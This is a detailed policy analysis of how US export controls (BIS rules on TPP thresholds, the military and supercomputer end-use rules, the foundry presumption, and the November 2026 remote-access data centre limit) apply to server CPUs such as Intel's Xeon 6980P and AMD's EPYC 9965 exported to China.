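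In its 2006 rule, BIS set the limit for computers at an APP of 0.75, partly because China could already build clusters that reached that level from commodity processors. By the same reasoning, China's LX2, with a TPP of 7680, would support a higher limit on CPUs. This argument is weaker than the one in 2006, because anyone could buy the parts for those clusters, while outsiders don't know how many LX2 chips China can make.

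Fixed limits also become outdated quickly. At its base clock, a single 6980P has an APP of about 2.5, more than three times the 2006 limit for an entire computer. Governments have raised the APP limit repeatedly since then, but BIS has not changed the TPP thresholds since setting them in October 2023.

### Military use and the Tianhe-2 refusal

In 2003 BIS stopped requiring licences for most exports of general-purpose microprocessors, but not for military use. Section 744.17 of the export regulations requires a licence if the exporter knows that a processor is meant for a military use or a military user in Country Group D:1, which includes China. BIS can also impose the requirement by informing the exporter. The rule covers processors with encryption functions, so Intel's classification of the 6980P under an encryption code would not exempt it.

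Every current server CPU far exceeds the rule's minimum speed, so in practice the rule's reach depends on what the exporter knows. A distributor that sells processors from stock may never learn who installs them.

The most visible case of BIS blocking a CPU sale involved Tianhe-2, a supercomputer built by China's National University of Defense Technology. It became the world's fastest in 2013, with 32,000 Xeons and 48,000 Xeon Phis. Intel sold the Xeon Phi, which had dozens of small x86 cores and wide vector units, as a co-processor.

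In August 2014, the Commerce Department told Intel that it needed a licence to supply Xeon and Xeon Phi chips for Chinese supercomputer projects, including a planned upgrade of Tianhe-2. Intel applied, and the department refused; the refusal became public in April 2015. In February 2015, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added the university that developed Tianhe-2 and three national supercomputing centres to the Entity List, its list of organisations that need a licence to receive US goods. BIS said it believed Tianhe-2 and an earlier machine were being used in nuclear explosive activities.

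BIS did not have to show that the Xeons exceeded a performance limit, and other Chinese customers could still buy the same processors without a licence. The refusal delayed the upgrade, but China completed it a few years later with an accelerator the university designed itself. The rebuilt machine kept its old Xeons, so the case is better evidence that China could replace the Xeon Phi than that it could replace Intel's CPUs.

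BIS has since used the Entity List against Chinese CPU designers too. In June 2019 it listed Hygon, which made server processors based on AMD's Zen design, along with the joint ventures through which AMD had licensed the technology. In April 2021 it added Phytium, which designs Arm-based processors, and the national supercomputing centre in Shenzhen. Supplying a listed organisation requires a licence even for an ordinary CPU with a TPP of a few hundred.

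### The supercomputer rule

Since October 2022, BIS has also controlled chips based on the machine they will go into. Under § 744.23, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that a chip will be used in a supercomputer in China or another D:5 country. The rule applies to export classifications that cover ordinary processors, including 3A991 and 5A992, so a CPU can need a licence regardless of its TPP.

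BIS defines a supercomputer as a system with a theoretical peak of at least 100 petaflops (100,000 trillion operations per second) on 64-bit numbers, or 200 petaflops on 32-bit numbers, within 41,600 cubic feet (about 1,180 cubic metres). That space is enough for several hundred racks.

Because AMX doesn't speed up 64-bit arithmetic, this definition ranks processors differently from TPP. The table uses the all-core turbo clock for the 6980P and the highest published clock for the other two. It counts 32 operations per core per cycle for Intel and AMD, and 16 for Arm, assuming four vector units per Arm core.

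| Processor | TPP | Trillions of 64-bit operations per second | Processors needed for 100 petaflops |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD EPYC 9965 | 1455 | 22.7 | 4,399 |
| Intel Xeon 6980P | 6711 | 13.1 | 7,630 |
| Arm AGI CPU | 1031 | 8.1 | 12,421 |

AMD's processor has less than a quarter of the 6980P's TPP, but a buyer would need far fewer of them than 6980Ps to build a supercomputer. The actual number needed would be somewhat higher for all three processors, because a processor slows down under heavy vector work.

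The rule affects Arm's plan to sell the AGI CPU in China. The 336-processor system from Arm and Supermicro has a peak performance of about 2.7 petaflops. A Chinese customer that connected 37 of them in one hall would have a supercomputer by BIS's definition. Arm could sell a single system without a licence, but it would need a licence to sell the 37 if it knew the customer planned to connect them.

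### The foundry presumption

BIS can regulate chips made in Taiwan or South Korea because the factories use American technology, software and tools. But a foundry makes chips to a customer's design and may not know what the chips can do. BIS worried that Chinese companies were ordering AI chips through shell companies and giving false specifications.

In its January 2025 rule in the Federal Register, BIS explained that TPP was a poor test for a foundry to apply because a contract may forbid the foundry to analyse the customer's design file, and the file may not reveal the chip's performance anyway. A further problem for CPUs is that TPP depends on clock speed. However, a foundry knows which manufacturing process it uses, and it can find out from the packaging company roughly how many transistors the finished product contains.

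BIS therefore based its presumption on those two facts. The presumption covers every logic chip made on a 16/14-nanometre or more advanced process, or with non-planar transistors. BIS also presumes that such a chip is meant for data centres. As ArentFox Schiff pointed out, this denies the chip the exclusion for products not meant for data centres, so a laptop CPU from an unknown designer initially falls in the same class as an Nvidia A100.

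There are three ways to overcome the presumption:

| Route | What the foundry or packaging company relies on |
|---|---|
| a | The designer is approved or authorised |
| b | The foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the D:5 countries, and confirms a low transistor count |
| c | A packaging company approved by BIS confirms a low transistor count |

For routes b and c, the limit is 30 billion transistors, with the increases for 2027 and 2029 if the package has no high-bandwidth memory. (BIS's explanation of the rule gives no figure for 2028.)

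The exporter estimates the transistor count by multiplying each die's area by the number of transistors that the process can fit into a square millimetre. A die full of input and output circuits therefore gets the same count as a die of the same size full of logic, even though its circuits are less tightly packed. On a process that fits 100 million transistors per square millimetre, the limit of 30 billion transistors corresponds to 300 mm² of silicon. A package with 1,500 mm² exceeds the limit on any process that fits more than 20 million per square millimetre. In practice, large server CPUs have to use route a, while a small desktop or phone processor could also use route b or c.

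### How a CPU designer gets through

Approved designers are companies that the US government has vetted. The first list had 33 companies, including most American designers of server CPUs: Intel, AMD, Nvidia, Amazon and IBM. When TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry, makes an EPYC CPU for AMD, AMD's status as an approved designer overcomes the presumption.

Arm and Fujitsu were not on the first list, but they could still count as authorised designers. This status is for companies headquartered in Taiwan or in certain countries, including Britain and Japan, that belong to international export control groups. Neither the company nor its ultimate parent may be located in Macau or a D:5 country. The company must also give the foundry information about itself and its chips, which the foundry sends to BIS every quarter.

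BIS meant this status to be temporary. It originally planned to limit the status to companies that had applied for approval after 13 April 2026. BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved that date to 31 December 2026 to give companies more time to apply and BIS more time to process applications. BIS expected the extension to lead to 20 more approved designers. After the new date, an applicant keeps its authorised status for 180 days from its application, so a company that applied on the last day would have until the end of June 2027.

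If Arm were neither approved nor authorised at that point, its foundry would have to treat the AGI CPU as a 3A090.a chip, although the processor's TPP is at most about 1031. This presumption applies only to exports by foundries and packaging companies, so once Arm has received its processors, it can classify them by their actual performance when it sells them on. The presumption also does not apply to chips already in certain computers, such as those classified under 4A090.

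This is the clearest case in which BIS's AI chip rules apply to CPUs. But it is weak evidence of how BIS reads the TPP thresholds, because the presumption also covers phone processors and network chips. BIS wanted a test that a foundry could not get wrong, and it accepted that the test would initially catch many harmless chips.

### What the November 2026 rule narrowed

Companies headquartered in China have never been able to use route a. Until November 2026, however, they could have smaller chips made at TSMC or Samsung through routes b and c. The rule that took effect on 19 November closed both routes for many designers. According to 이 (2026), in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, a report in a South Korean technology newspaper, the restriction applies if the designer is located in one of these places, or if its ultimate parent has its headquarters there:

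- Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, which include China and Russia
- Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil

The article describes the change as a response to Chinese companies that set up front companies in South-East Asia and split a design into chips below the transistor limit. Part of the burden falls on genuine small South-East Asian designers and on packaging companies. BIS had approved 24 companies for route c, six of them South Korean.

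The new rules affected orders immediately. The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026), a Reuters report citing two people familiar with the matter, describes instructions at TSMC to halt affected Chinese orders at 16 nanometres and below unless the customer obtains a US licence. Affected designers can generally still use 28- and 40-nanometre processes, but without high-bandwidth memory or advanced packaging. TSMC said only that it would comply with the new rules as applicable.

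TSMC could previously clear certain Chinese designs by checking their computing power and other technical characteristics, but it can no longer do so for affected customers. The presumption is not limited to Chinese AI chips, although The Straits Times discusses the change as a blow to them.

For example, a Chinese desktop CPU with 150 mm² of silicon on a process that fits 90 million transistors per square millimetre would have an estimated 13.5 billion transistors. Before 19 November, the foundry could have overcome the presumption by packaging it outside China. Now the foundry has to treat it as a 3A090.a chip, even if its TPP is below 100. The change makes less difference for large Chinese server CPUs, because they would usually have exceeded 30 billion transistors already.

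A Chinese company can buy a finished EPYC 9965 without a licence, provided that neither the company nor the intended use is restricted. It cannot, on the same terms, have TSMC make a much slower CPU that the company designed itself. CSET had worried that a Chinese company could license CPU technology and build a processor that it would not be allowed to buy. The presumption makes that harder, at least at foundries that depend on US technology.

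### The limit for data centres

The November rule also introduced a control on renting out computing power. The law firm Wiley notes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that BIS concluded in 2009 that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity through the cloud. BIS reaffirmed that position in 2014. A Chinese company could therefore go to another country to rent chips that it was not allowed to import.

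BIS used new § 744.24 to control the hardware behind cloud access, rather than declaring the access itself to be an export. A company needs a licence to export advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will provide more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP to companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, or to their foreign subsidiaries. BIS will review applications case by case. It made an exception for commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops and social media companies use.

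Several features make the limit hard to avoid. Morrison Foerster explains that BIS adds up the TPP of data centres that share resources and balance work between them. The control also applies if a centre takes on Chinese customers after receiving the chips. Exporters can't rely on the usual allowance for foreign products with only a small share of US parts. Data centres that exceeded the limit before the rule was published have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

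Unlike in 3A090, BIS here adds up the TPP of thousands of chips, and it does not factor in performance density. The table shows how many processors it would take to exceed a total TPP of 12,000,000. The figure for Nvidia's H200 comes from its rating of 989 teraflops on 16-bit numbers.

| Processor | TPP | Number needed |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 15,824 | 759 |
| Nvidia A100 | 4992 | 2,404 |
| Xeon 6980P at the all-core turbo | 6711 | 1,789 |
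| Xeon 6980P at the base clock | 4194 | 2,862 |

About 1,790 of Intel's processors would fill 895 ordinary two-processor servers, a modest installation for a cloud company. The processors alone would draw 0.9 megawatts.

The CPUs could also matter in a data centre full of GPUs. A server with eight H200s has a TPP of about 126,600. Two 6980Ps, if they count, would raise the total to about 140,000. A data centre would then cross the limit with 86 such servers instead of 95.

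Section 744.24 covers items classified under 3A090 (except high-bandwidth memory), 4A090 and the related .z items, including 5A992.z. Under Intel's published classification of the 6980P, 5A992.C, the section does not cover a shipment of the chips to a data centre, however many Chinese customers the centre has.

Counting uncontrolled CPUs towards the total would make little sense, because an operator could then cross the 12,000,000 limit by renting out ordinary web servers containing about 8,250 of AMD's EPYC 9965 CPUs. BIS's stated concern is computing power for training and running advanced AI models, which fits a total that counts only controlled chips.

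The November rule also makes Intel's classification matter more. BIS now requires a licence for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. Companies with US headquarters or a US parent are exempt, but their suppliers have to file reports. If the 6980P is a controlled chip, a local cloud company in Singapore can't order it from a distributor without a licence.

### BIS's public record on CPUs under 3A090

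BIS has repeatedly left open whether 3A090 covers CPUs. Its October 2022 and October 2023 rules do not settle the question, and neither do the answers it published in December 2023. In January 2025, BIS explained the foundry presumption in terms of "logic" chips, without discussing CPUs. Its January 2026 policy on case-by-case review sorts chips by TPP and memory bandwidth, not by type.

The November 2026 rule follows the same pattern. Its opening summary refers to "advanced semiconductors" and announces no change to the calculation of TPP. Morrison Foerster does not list such a change among the rule's four main changes either. According to BIS (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule to close a gap in remote access. A technical question about CPUs would have been minor in that context.

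Other kinds of evidence add little:

| Where BIS or Congress could have taken a position | What is publicly known |
|---|---|
| Letters imposing licence requirements | Those that Nvidia, AMD and Intel have disclosed concerned GPUs and AI accelerators |
| Enforcement | The prominent smuggling cases involved Nvidia GPUs; no public case appears to treat a CPU as a 3A090 chip |
| Bills in Congress | The Chip Security Act, as introduced in May 2025, identifies products by ECCN and so leaves the classification of CPUs to BIS |

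These sources would not reveal every BIS letter or investigation. BIS does not publish its letters to individual companies, and a company has to disclose one to investors only if the effect on its business is large enough. A letter about two expensive Xeon models might not meet that test. An investigation can also last years before BIS announces a penalty.

BIS may not have said whether 3A090 covers CPUs because it thinks they are obviously outside it, or because no one has forced it to examine the question. The first explanation is harder to believe because CSET publicly and directly asked BIS to clarify the matter in August 2024. BIS has amended the advanced chip rules several times since then, and could have exempted CPUs with a single sentence.

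An exporter cannot treat BIS's silence as permission, because BIS can impose civil penalties even on a company that did not know it was breaking the rules, normally for up to five years after the export. A distributor that sold a 6980P to China without a licence in late 2024 could therefore be penalised until late 2029 if BIS decided that the processor was already a 3A090.a chip when it was exported.

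The public can comment on the November rule until 19 January 2027. Intel, a distributor or a cloud company could ask in a comment whether CPUs count towards the 12,000,000 limit. BIS could hardly answer without saying which CPUs the advanced chip controls cover.
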